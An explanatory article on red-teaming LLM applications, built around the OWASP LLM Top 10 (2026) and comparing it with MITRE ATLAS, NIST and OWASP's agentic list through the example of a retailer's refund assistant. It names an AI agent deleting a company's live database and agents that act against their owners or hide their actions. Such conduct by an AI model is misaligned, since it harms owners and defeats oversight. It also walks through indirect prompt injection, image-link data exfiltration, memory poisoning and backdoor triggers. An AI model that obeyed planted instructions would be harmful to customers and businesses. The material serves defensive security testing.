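# Red-teaming LLM applications against the OWASP Top 10 and other vulnerability catalogues

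## What is red-teaming of an LLM application?

Red-teaming an LLM application means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before someone else does. An LLM application is a product, such as a support chatbot or an email assistant, built around a large language model (LLM), which is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attackers are usually colleagues of the people who built the product, or an outside firm. They often work through a catalogue of vulnerability categories, which are classes of failure such as disclosure of sensitive data. The best-known catalogue is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.

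Red-teaming predates LLMs, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team began in 2018 with conventional security flaws and attacks on older machine-learning models, and had covered more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024.

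OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose Top 10 lists help developers and security staff set priorities. The third edition of its LLM list, published in August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). OWASP (2026) reports hundreds of contributing experts and more than 10,000 downloads within 48 hours, but these are its own figures, and security vendors are among its sponsors. Public bodies also refer people to the list, which is better evidence of its standing. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) suggests using it to help write attack scenarios, and David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cites its ranking.

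### The parts of an LLM application

For example, a retailer might put a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant reads help pages and order records, and it can issue refunds.

The model inside the retailer's application probably belongs to another company, so the application sends text to that company's server and gets text back. The retailer's developers write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the customer does not see. It might restrict the conversation to the shop's business and allow refunds only on goods returned within 30 days. When a customer asks a question, a search component finds help pages that seem relevant and adds them to the text sent to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

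The model also has two tools, one for looking up an order and one for issuing a refund. A language model can only produce text, so "using a tool" means it outputs a request in an agreed format and the retailer's ordinary code carries it out. Guardrails are filters or rules outside the model that check its inputs, outputs or actions. The retailer might screen customers' messages before they reach the model, scan its answers for card numbers, and have the refund code reject any sum over £100. A chat window then displays the answer and turns formatting marks into links and images.

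The chat window can also leak data if it loads images from any web address that appears in an answer. An attacker who can influence the answer can put a customer's order details into an image address that points to the attacker's server, and the customer's browser sends the details there when it loads the image. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends defending against this kind of image flaw both by controlling what the model outputs and by using code to clean web addresses before anything displays them.

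### Instructions and data in one stream

The application joins the system prompt, the help pages, the order record and the customer's message end to end, and the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers label the sections and train models to give the system prompt priority. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and the training only makes some continuations more likely than others.

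David C explains the consequence by comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers fixed that with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never executes the data. Current LLMs have no such separation. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem in LLMs, and he advises people to design applications on the assumption that attackers can always confuse the model.

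Prompt injection is input that makes the model depart from its developer's instructions. It is direct if the user types it. For example, a customer of the retailer might pose as a manager with authority to waive the refund policy. It is indirect if it arrives in data that the model reads. For example, if buyers can add a delivery note at checkout, someone could write an instruction there, and the model would read it when looking up the order. A filter that screens only chat messages would miss that instruction.

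An indirect injection can harm someone other than the retailer. In one scenario in OWASP's guide, an attacker posts a product review containing a phishing link. The application retrieves the review while preparing a summary, and a shopper who trusts the summary clicks the link.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse, such as help with a weapon. Safety training teaches the model its maker's rules, which don't cover the retailer's refund policy, so a model that withstands every known jailbreak may still issue a refund for shoes that were never returned. Jailbreaks and prompt injections often use the same methods. For example, the Japan AI Safety Institute classifies role-play and disguised encodings as direct prompt injection, and testers also use both for jailbreaks.

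Prompt injection can do more damage when an application has tools. According to David C, the possible damage equals the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the retailer, that is the worst a thief could do with the refund tool. The £100 cap therefore offers better protection than another sentence in the system prompt, because it applies whatever the model outputs. Such limits on permissions, data and actions are called containment.

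### One test from start to finish

A red-team run consists of many small tests. In one test, a tester chooses Excessive Agency, the third category on OWASP's 2026 list. This category covers the harm an application can do when its model has too much power to act. The tester then writes an attack goal that describes an observable event, such as the assistant refunding a particular test order that was delivered 90 days ago and never returned. "Misuse the refund tool" would be too vague, because two people could read the same transcript and disagree about whether it had happened.

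Next the tester sends the attack, in this example the false claim to be a manager. The target is preferably a staging copy of the application that has the live version's prompt, tools and filters but moves no real money. A single attempt is weak evidence because a model's output varies between attempts, and a message that fails once may work later. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore tells teams to set clear criteria for success and a matching number of repetitions. In this example, the tester makes 20 attempts.

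The judge then decides whether each attempt reached the goal. A judge can be a rule, a classifier, another model or a person. For this goal, a simple rule that checks the payments ledger is enough. The chat transcript could be misleading, because the assistant might announce a refund that was never issued. Suppose the ledger shows three refunds.

The last step is to record the results. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the query log, a full list of prompts and responses, as the most thorough output a red-teaming tool can give. The retailer's log should also include the tool calls, the model version and the system prompt, so that someone can repeat the attack after a fix. Published results usually reduce this record to an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful under a stated counting rule.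 Three refunds in 20 attempts give an ASR of 15 percent if each attempt counts separately, but other rules would give different figures from the same log.

A good record also shows where a failed attack stopped. The Japan AI Safety Institute has testers follow an attack through three points. The attack must get past the input checks or into a document the model will read, make the model produce the harmful output, and then get past any safeguards between that output and its effect. If the model requests a £150 refund and the cap blocks it, the attack has failed and the ledger shows no refund, but the team has learned that only the cap prevented it.

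### Categories and techniques

In that test, the vulnerability category was Excessive Agency, and the attack technique, or way of provoking the failure, was the claim of authority. The two vary independently. The same claim might extract another customer's address, which is disclosure of sensitive information, and an instruction in a delivery note might trigger the same refund. A team that tries one technique against each of ten categories can therefore say it has tested all ten while leaving most combinations untried. A run's coverage depends on its techniques, input channels and system layers as well as its categories.

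Bullwinkel and colleagues break an attack down further, into the actor, the techniques used, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the resulting impact. In their example, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose LLM assistant summarises their inbox. The weakness is that the model cannot reliably tell instructions from content. The impact depends on the link the assistant then shows the user, which might install malware or steal data. The actor may also expose a failure unintentionally, as when a retail customer words a complaint oddly and receives money by mistake.

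Microsoft's team plans in the opposite order, starting with a possible impact and working back to the ways it could happen. For the retailer, this would mean starting with lost money and leaked order data before choosing techniques.

Prompt injection can be classed as either a risk or a technique. OWASP ranks it as a risk, while the Microsoft case studies list it as a technique, using labels from MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. So a reader who sees "prompt injection: passed" in a test report can't tell what the injection was supposed to achieve.

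### The bare model and the whole application

The simplest test sends prompts straight to the model, without the retailer's system prompt, documents or tools. It can show whether the model refuses harmful requests, but not whether customers can obtain improper refunds, because the bare model has no refund tool. The Japan AI Safety Institute also warns that a system may be insecure even when the external model it is built on is well tested and secure. In its criteria for choosing red-teaming vendors, OWASP distinguishes meaningful adversarial testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings.

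Real attacks often involve several parts of an application. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which testers first discovered the names of internal functions through prompt injections in a less widely used language. The testers then planted instructions in data the model would read, which led it to write a script that called those functions, and they ran the script to extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed the last step. Some attacks depend little on the model. OWASP writes that most of the exploits against Microsoft's Copilot shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024 took advantage of weak search permissions.

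The guide accordingly divides red-teaming of generative AI into four areas. Its checklists use the name "system" for the infrastructure area.

| Area | What it includes | A possible test of the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Bias, toxic output, resistance to jailbreaks, leakage of training data | Ask the bare model for content it should refuse |
| Implementation | System prompt, guardrails, retrieved documents | Plant an instruction in a help page and see whether answers change |
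| Infrastructure | Access controls, supply chain, rate limits, code that acts on model output | Call the refund service directly, bypassing the assistant |
| Runtime behaviour | Interaction with people and other AI components, over-reliance, business processes | See whether staff approve a bad refund because the assistant recommends it |

Few teams can test all four equally well. A retailer that rents its model cannot inspect the training data. For this reason, a worked example from the Japan AI Safety Institute leaves that data out of the exercise. Testing the last row takes people more than software, because the failure occurs when an employee stops checking.

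### Penetration tests and benchmarks

A penetration test looks for exploitable technical flaws in software and networks, such as a refund service that accepts requests from anyone. Red-teaming in the older security sense pursues an adversary's goal by whatever route works, and often also tests whether the defenders notice. Testing an LLM application draws on both, and OWASP identifies two main additions. The harms include biased or dangerous content, which a conventional test would ignore, and the results are probabilistic. An attack on the retailer's assistant may succeed in three attempts out of 20, whereas a thief either has the network administrator's password or does not. The retailer still needs the penetration test, because an attacker could exploit an unprotected refund service without having to manipulate the assistant.

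Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, defines a benchmark as a set of predetermined prompts that is the same for every model, which makes scores comparable. Red-teamers instead write attacks for a particular system and adapt them when one starts to work, so results from different exercises are hard to compare. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined, while part of their team's work is to find harms that nobody has defined yet.

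In practice, people also use the word "red-teaming" for a good deal of benchmarking. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and placed them on a range from ready-made tools that run a fixed set of prompts to frameworks that require the team to supply its own data and code. It uses the analogy of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks, they will test the locks, and the bank will learn little about whether someone could talk an employee into opening the door. Similarly, a retailer that runs a ready-made scanner against its assistant gets a quick and repeatable result, but the scanner's prompts don't cover the retailer's 30-day refund rule, so someone who knows that rule has to write the test.

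## What is on the OWASP LLM Top 10, and how is it ranked?

The third edition of OWASP's LLM list is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Each of the ten entries has an identifier that combines its rank with the edition's year, so LLM03:2026 is the third entry in the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition covered the same ten subjects in a different order and had a different name for one of them.

| 2026 rank | Name in 2026 | 2025 rank | Change |
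|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | None |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | None |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Up 3 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Down 1 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Down 1 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Up 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Up 2 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 (as System Prompt Leakage) | Down 1 |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Down 1 |
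| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Down 5 |

Unbounded Consumption rose further up the list than Excessive Agency, as the testing firm DeepStrike (2026) points out. A guide from the security vendor Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), wrongly calls Excessive Agency the biggest climb.

The list covers models used as one component of an application. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that act more independently, and advises people to read both.

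### The ten risks

Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) covers direct and indirect injections. According to a summary of the ten entries by Respan (2026), a red-teaming vendor, the 2026 edition adds instructions hidden in images and audio. If the retailer's assistant accepts photos of damaged goods, a customer could submit one containing an instruction that the model would read but an employee would not notice. An injection can also outlast the conversation if the assistant saves notes about each customer, because an instruction planted in those notes will reach the model in later chats.

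Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026) means that confidential data reaches a person or system with no right to it. The obvious case is an assistant telling one customer another customer's address. Respan's summary also includes leaks through logs, the details a model passes to its tools, and even the time the model takes to respond. If the retailer's assistant copied an address into a log that an outside analytics firm reads, that would also be a disclosure, even if the chat looked normal.

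The retailer's improper refund was an example of Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026). Infosecurity Magazine gives its three main causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The refund tool would have excessive functionality if it could also change delivery addresses, which the assistant never needs to do. The order-lookup tool would have excessive permissions if it logged in to the database with an account that could delete orders. The assistant would have excessive autonomy if it could issue large refunds without an employee's approval. An improper refund can happen without an attacker, because the model can also issue one after misreading a complaint.

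Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) covers weaknesses in what a team obtains from others, including training data, models, hosting platforms and adapters, which are small files that adjust a model's behaviour. Suppose the retailer ran its own model and downloaded an adapter to improve its answers in Polish. An attacker might have replaced that file with one that directs customers to a fraudulent shop. The 2026 edition widened this entry to include falsely labelled models and files. A download page can describe where a file came from, but the retailer needs a digital signature or a similar check to confirm it.

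Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) happens when corrupted data changes how the application behaves. The data can enter during training or later, when the application collects or retrieves documents. For example, someone with access to the retailer's help pages could change the refund period from 30 days to 90, and the assistant would repeat the false rule to customers. A poisoned model can be harder to detect because it may behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The 2026 edition also includes the use of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) to remove a model's safety behaviour.

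An application is vulnerable to Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026) if someone can use it so heavily that the bill becomes unsustainable, the service slows down for everyone else, or an attacker can copy the model from its answers. A rival could send the retailer's assistant long, complicated questions all night at almost no cost to itself. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by the software-security company ReversingLabs, says that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes. An assistant caught in a loop can also run up a large bill by accident. A limit on messages per minute would not be enough, so the retailer also needs a cap on spending.

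Misinformation (LLM07:2026) is wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a decision or an automated process. The retailer's assistant might wrongly tell a customer that sale items can be returned within 60 days, and the customer might buy a coat because of it. Invicti says the 2025 entry was mostly about people who trusted fluent answers too much. The 2026 entry gives more attention to software that acts on false output. If the assistant mistakenly records a parcel as lost, the warehouse system may send a replacement before anyone reads the record.

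Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026) is the unauthorised extraction or reconstruction of material that the application gives the model but does not show the user. The entry used to be called System Prompt Leakage, but it now also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and other instructions. A customer who learned about the retailer's £100 refund cap could split a large false claim into several smaller ones. SecureFlag, a security-training company, argues that the wording of a prompt matters less than the mistakes it reveals, such as a password left in it or a rule that only the model enforces. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover everything in the hidden context.

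Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026) affect the search component, which often finds relevant help pages by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so similar texts have similar numbers. If the retailer's software supplier keeps several shops' documents in one database without separating them properly, a customer's search could return another shop's private price list. Attackers can also sometimes reconstruct a text from its embedding. Respan's summary distinguishes these attacks from prompt injection because they can work even when the documents contain no instructions.

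Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026) is a failure to check the model's output before another program uses it. The retailer has this problem if its chat window automatically loads images from any address in an answer, which the 2026 entry covers. It also has the problem if an internal dashboard treats the assistant's summary of a complaint as web code, because a script in the summary could then run in an employee's browser. This failure differs from misinformation because the summary might be accurate.

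The entries overlap because they describe different parts of a failure. Prompt injection is a cause, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a condition that lets a small error do a lot of damage. For example, a delivery note might instruct the assistant to look up another customer's order and put the address into an image link. The instruction is prompt injection, and the lookup tool's access to every order is excessive agency. Loading the image automatically is improper output handling, and the theft of the address is disclosure. Anyone counting incidents has to decide whether to record this under one category or all four.

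### Earlier editions

OWASP produced a draft of the list in May 2023 and version 1.1 that October, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* The 2025 edition followed in November 2024. Prompt injection has ranked first in every version.

The 2025 edition added System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. To make room, it merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and split Insecure Plugin Design, which covered badly designed tools, between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. It also renamed Overreliance as Misinformation, shifting the emphasis from the user's misplaced trust to the output. Sensitive Information Disclosure rose from sixth place to second.

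The 2026 edition kept the same ten subjects. It added newer attacks to existing entries because, according to Respan, OWASP thought several thin new categories would split up the list for no benefit. An entry can therefore grow while its rank falls. Improper Output Handling fell from second in 2023 to tenth in 2026, but it now covers more, including insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, creator of the OWASP project DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

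That may be right, but the change in rank is weak evidence for it, because OWASP also changed how it ranks the categories. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement, while the 2026 edition also counts incident data. A category could therefore have moved because the risk changed, the voters changed their minds, or incident data was added. There is good reason to think the data raised Misinformation's rank, since voters still placed it near the bottom.

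### Votes and incidents

For the 2026 edition, OWASP combined a vote by hundreds of practitioners with data on 7,714 incidents from public software vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project then built classifiers to read the records. The classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort.

The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders said they favoured the vote because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one unusual year of data to outweigh the practitioners' votes. They gave the incident data a quarter because that was enough to move an entry by a tier when the two sources differed widely, but not enough to rewrite the list on its own.

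The votes and the incident data agreed on some categories. Invicti calls Sensitive Information Disclosure the only entry where they matched fully, and both also supported a high rank for Excessive Agency. They disagreed sharply on two others. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation received few votes but had many incidents.

Votes and incident counts must be on a common scale before the weights can be applied, so the order also depends on how they are converted. One simple method would be to take a weighted average of the ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incident data, so its average would be at best 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). If Sensitive Information Disclosure was second in both, as Invicti's description suggests, its average would be 2, and it would replace prompt injection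 in first place.

Another method would score each category from 0 to 1 on each measure. With the highest possible vote and no incidents, prompt injection would finish with 0.75. A category that scored 0.7 on both measures would finish with 0.70, so prompt injection would stay first. OWASP's published order looks more like the result of this method. If so, the ranking depends on the size of a category's lead in the vote as well as its position.

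Prompt injection's low rank in the data also implies that OWASP sorted incidents into more than ten candidate categories, since at least ten must have ranked above it. This matters because the number of incidents in a category depends on how narrowly it is defined. For example, if attacks hidden in images had their own category at that stage, they would not have counted as prompt injection.

### Why prompt injection has few recorded incidents

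OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the public record understates the risk because it leaves out the attacks that defences stopped. Invicti goes further and says low incident counts mean the defences are working.

A low count of recorded prompt injection incidents can arise in several ways. The count is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed, the share of those that become public, and the share of those that the classifiers file under prompt injection. The invented figures in this table show how four situations could produce the same count.

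| Situation | Attempts | Succeed | Become public | Filed as prompt injection | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| Little reporting | 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 100% | 50 |
| Filed in other categories | 100,000 | 1% | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| Few attackers | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 100% | 50 |

Only the first situation fits OWASP's explanation. In the fourth, practitioners may be more worried about prompt injection than the current number of attacks justifies. A total count does not show which of the four applies, and several may be true at once.

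Some evidence counts against the idea that defences explain most of the gap. Wilson himself says attackers are improving at prompt injection faster than models are improving at detecting it. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route, so strong defences could not explain a shortage of incidents there. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of personal data, yet Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks high in the incident record.

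One reply is that good defences can limit the damage from an attack without making the model harder to fool. A retailer with strict limits on refunds may suffer many successful injections but lose almost nothing, so no incident would reach a database. This argument is reasonable and fits OWASP's general advice to contain the damage, but testing it would require figures on blocked attempts or on losses at well-defended and poorly defended companies.

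Under-reporting is at least as plausible. A vulnerability database mainly lists flaws in products that many organisations use, so a weakness in one shop's own assistant is unlikely to appear there. If the retailer discovered that a delivery note had triggered a refund, it would probably fix the problem and say nothing. But many countries legally require companies to report serious leaks of personal data, and a customer who receives a false answer can easily make it public by posting a screenshot.

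Classification could also have a large effect. For comparison, a separate public dataset that OWASP is not known to have used, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, allows several OWASP categories for one incident. Under that rule, the theft of an address through a delivery note would count as both prompt injection and disclosure. A classifier limited to one category might well choose disclosure, because a brief report is more likely to mention the stolen address than the instruction that led to it. The 1,075 records without enough detail could include more such cases, since the cause of an incident is often unknown.

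A team could get a very different order of risks from the same year if it used a different mix of sources or stricter rules than this dataset's for what counts as an incident. The dataset includes attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and it has an entry for each type of attack in some red-teaming tools. It leaves out harms from bias or unfairness unless there is also a security failure. Some of its 7,725 entries have had no human review.

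The mix of sources may also help explain why misinformation ranks so high. In MIT's charts of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, a language model classed only about half of the incidents as intentionally caused. If OWASP's database of harms is similar, it contains many cases without an attacker. These could include misinformation but would rarely include prompt injection, which usually requires someone to plant an instruction. The security specialists who voted may have been thinking mostly about attackers. Patel makes the related point that the vote shows what practitioners worry about, while the data shows what has caused harm.

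OWASP could test the classification explanation fairly easily by taking a sample of the 6,639 incidents, having people mark every category that contributed to each one, and counting how often prompt injection appears. Under-reporting would be harder to measure because that would require confidential records from companies, insurers or the firms that investigate breaches. Until someone does this work, the low count is only weak evidence that prompt injection is a minor risk or that the defences against it are working.

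### What a rank means for one application

In the project's code repository, OWASP calls the list an awareness document that represents a broad consensus about the most critical risks. The ranking is therefore an average of opinion and experience across many applications, and an individual application may have very different risks. For example, an assistant that retrieves no documents may have no vector weaknesses, while a customer-service assistant that can pay out money needs its permissions checked.

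Readers also cannot work out the probability of an incident from a rank. Even if the 6,639 incidents were a perfect record, nobody knows how many applications ran without an incident. The ranks also do not show how much the risks differ in seriousness. The third risk might be almost level with the fourth, or twice as serious.

High ranks are still useful to a team that has not yet thought about its risks. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says in OWASP's announcement that companies know where to start because the vote and the data agree on Excessive Agency. Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the advice is sensible for anyone whose application has powerful tools.

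The rank does not determine what to do about the risk, however. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, is sceptical of Excessive Agency's high place and argues that restricting an AI system too much will stop it from finding and repairing its own security flaws. That might matter for a system that maintains software, but it is a poor reason to give the retailer's assistant more control over refunds, since the assistant's job is to serve customers.

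The retailer would do better to consider how much harm each failure could do. The refund cap already limits the loss from any single payment to £100, but an unsafe chat window could leak the details of every order the assistant looks up. Fixing the window, which comes under the tenth entry on the list, may prevent more harm than another attempt to block injections, the first entry.

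## How do other catalogues of vulnerabilities divide the same ground?

OWASP sorts its LLM list by weaknesses in the application. Other catalogues sort by what an attacker does, what the attacker wants, which risk an organisation must manage, or what harmful text a model produces. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 13 earlier works when they mention the many taxonomies of AI risk. The catalogue a team chooses affects which tests it thinks of writing and where it files the results.

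### What each catalogue sorts

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how conventional hackers behave. Both catalogues use a matrix of tactics (the stages of an attack) and techniques (the ways of carrying out each stage). The ATLAS matrix has a separate place for each step someone might take to steal from the retailer: studying the website, planting text where the assistant will read it, getting the model to call the refund tool and collecting the money.

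The November 2025 version of MITRE ATLAS had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log. Cunningham (2026) reports that Secure AI, a MITRE project with industry partners, has since added more techniques and case studies.

Many ATLAS entries come from contributors outside MITRE. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation*, invites industry researchers to help extend the matrix. Zenity contributed techniques for attacking AI agents, including the use of an agent's tools to send emails or update customer records. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher grades require a realistic demonstration or use in a real attack.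 A team with only two weeks for testing could start with the techniques that criminals have already used.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two catalogues with similar names. One, NIST AI 100-2, is a taxonomy of attacks written by NIST staff and co-authors from universities, companies and government. Its March 2025 edition divides attacks on generative AI into supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. It then divides them by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service, corrupting its behaviour, extracting private information or using the system for something its owner forbids.

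NIST AI 600-1, from July 2024, lists 12 risks for organisations to manage. NIST (2025) describes these as risks that are unique to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse. They include data privacy, information security, intellectual property and environmental impact. A red team can't test some of these. For example, it can't find out how much electricity the model used in training by sending messages to the retailer's assistant.

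AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that measures AI systems. A working group of companies and academics chose its 12 categories of hazardous content, which include violent crime, hate, self-harm and unqualified specialist advice. The benchmark sends prompts to a model and scores the replies, so it is useful for testing what a chatbot might write but of little use for testing what an assistant might do with a payment tool.

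Three widely used open-source red-teaming tools, NVIDIA's garak, Confident AI's DeepTeam, and Promptfoo, have their own catalogues. A category enters one of these lists when a developer writes code to test for it and the maintainers accept the code. The lists are therefore weighted towards failures that software can provoke with a prompt and recognise in a reply. They are also long and change with almost every release. DeepTeam has dozens of vulnerability types, and Promptfoo has more than 100 plugins, each of which tests for one kind of failure. Garak's catalogue consists of probes, many of which are attack techniques, such as disguising a request in an unusual encoding.

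These sizes are not comparable. OWASP has one entry for prompt injection, while garak covers it with many probes, so a tool with 100 entries is not ten times as thorough as OWASP's ten-entry list.

### The model as an actor

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says the list took more than 100 contributors and over a year of work. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists an expert review board. Two of its members, Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, co-wrote NIST AI 100-2. Two others help lead Microsoft's AI red team and co-wrote its paper on 100 products, and another is the chief technology officer of Zenity, which contributed to ATLAS. Agreement between these catalogues is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

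The LLM list treats the model as an application component that produces an answer when a program calls it, while the agentic list treats it as an actor that chooses its next step, uses tools to carry it out, and may remember what happened for the next task. Invicti notes that the 2026 entry on Excessive Agency refers readers to the agentic list when the model is an actor.

| Identifier | Name | What goes wrong | Incident named |
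|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended role | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component the agent loads as it runs | GitHub MCP exploit |
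| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted material alters the agent's later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages mislead other agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
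| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve something harmful | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent acts on its own against its owner's wishes, or conceals what it does | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for only six of the ten risks, though they write that "These are not theoretical risks". The incidents also differ in kind. In the Replit case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In EchoLeak, researchers demonstrated that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, and Microsoft reported no affected customers.

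The line between component and actor is not always clear. An instruction planted in the retailer's saved customer notes counts as prompt injection on the LLM list and as memory poisoning on the agentic one. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's guide, distinguishes LLM risks that end with the session from agentic risks that persist through stored memory and long-lived credentials, but the planted instruction persists and falls under both lists. The guide also points out that each agentic entry refers back to related entries on the LLM list.

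A team can settle most cases by looking at what its application can do. The retailer's assistant issues refunds, so the entries on goals and tools apply to it. The entry on messages between agents doesn't apply yet because the assistant works alone, but it would if the retailer let the assistant negotiate lost-parcel claims with a courier company's agent.

### One poisoned help page under four catalogues

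Suppose an attacker steals an employee's password and adds an instruction to one of the retailer's help pages. A customer working with the attacker asks the assistant a question that makes it retrieve the page. The assistant follows the instruction and refunds an order that was never returned, and the payments ledger records the payment.

| Catalogue | Likely labels | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
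| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Prompt Injection; Data and Model Poisoning; Excessive Agency | The order of events and the size of the loss |
| MITRE ATLAS | RAG Poisoning; LLM Prompt Injection; AI Agent Tool Invocation; External Harms | Which missing control the retailer should add |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection, with the goal of corrupting the system's behaviour | The refund tool's permissions |
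| NIST AI 600-1 | Information Security | How the attack worked |

All four classifications are reasonable, and each suits a different reader. A developer needs to know that the refund tool paid out without approval, which OWASP classifies as Excessive Agency. An investigator can use the sequence of ATLAS techniques to find where the attack could have been stopped. A risk manager may only need to know that the event belongs to the information security team.

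If the attacker had instead changed "30 days" to "90 days" on the help page, the assistant would have paid the same refund by relying on a false fact. OWASP's poisoning entry would still apply, but prompt injection would be a doubtful label because the page would contain no instruction to the model. A tester who plants only instructions would miss this attack.

The agentic list offers at least two more labels, Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse. The first is a good match. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, a vendor's version of the list with tests attached, gives poisoned external data as one cause of goal hijacking and financial loss as one result.

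AILuminate has no category for this event. The assistant's reply might be a polite sentence saying that the refund is on its way, with nothing hateful, violent or dangerous in it. If the assistant instead encouraged a distressed customer to harm themselves, AILuminate would have an exact category, while the OWASP LLM list would have at best a loose fit under Misinformation. ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it has no natural place for a false answer that the model gives to an honest customer. A team that relies on one catalogue will have similar gaps in its coverage.

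Crosswalks, tables that match one catalogue's entries to another's, help a team find such gaps. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 outside frameworks. But a match means only that two entries are related. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an unofficial guide, matches OWASP's prompt injection entry to two ATLAS techniques, injecting prompts and crafting adversarial data. A test of the first would leave the second untested. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a page of user-submitted crosswalks, warns that a listing does not imply that either resource fully covers the other. This limit matters when companies offer crosswalks as evidence of compliance.

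### What makes a catalogue usable for testing

Overlapping categories are acceptable in a catalogue written to raise awareness, but they distort counts of test results. Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026* describes an OWASP report that gives each of eight incidents labels from both the LLM and agentic lists. Counting each label as a separate problem would turn the eight incidents into at least 16 problems.

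Merging categories would lose information, so it is better to record technique, weakness and impact in separate columns, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do. In one of their case studies, the technique was prompt injection through text placed over an image, the weakness was insufficient safety training, and the impact was illegal content. The retailer could record the poisoned help page as one finding, with indirect injection as the technique, unapproved payments as the weakness and lost money as the impact. It could still attach several OWASP labels to that finding, as long as it counted findings and not labels.

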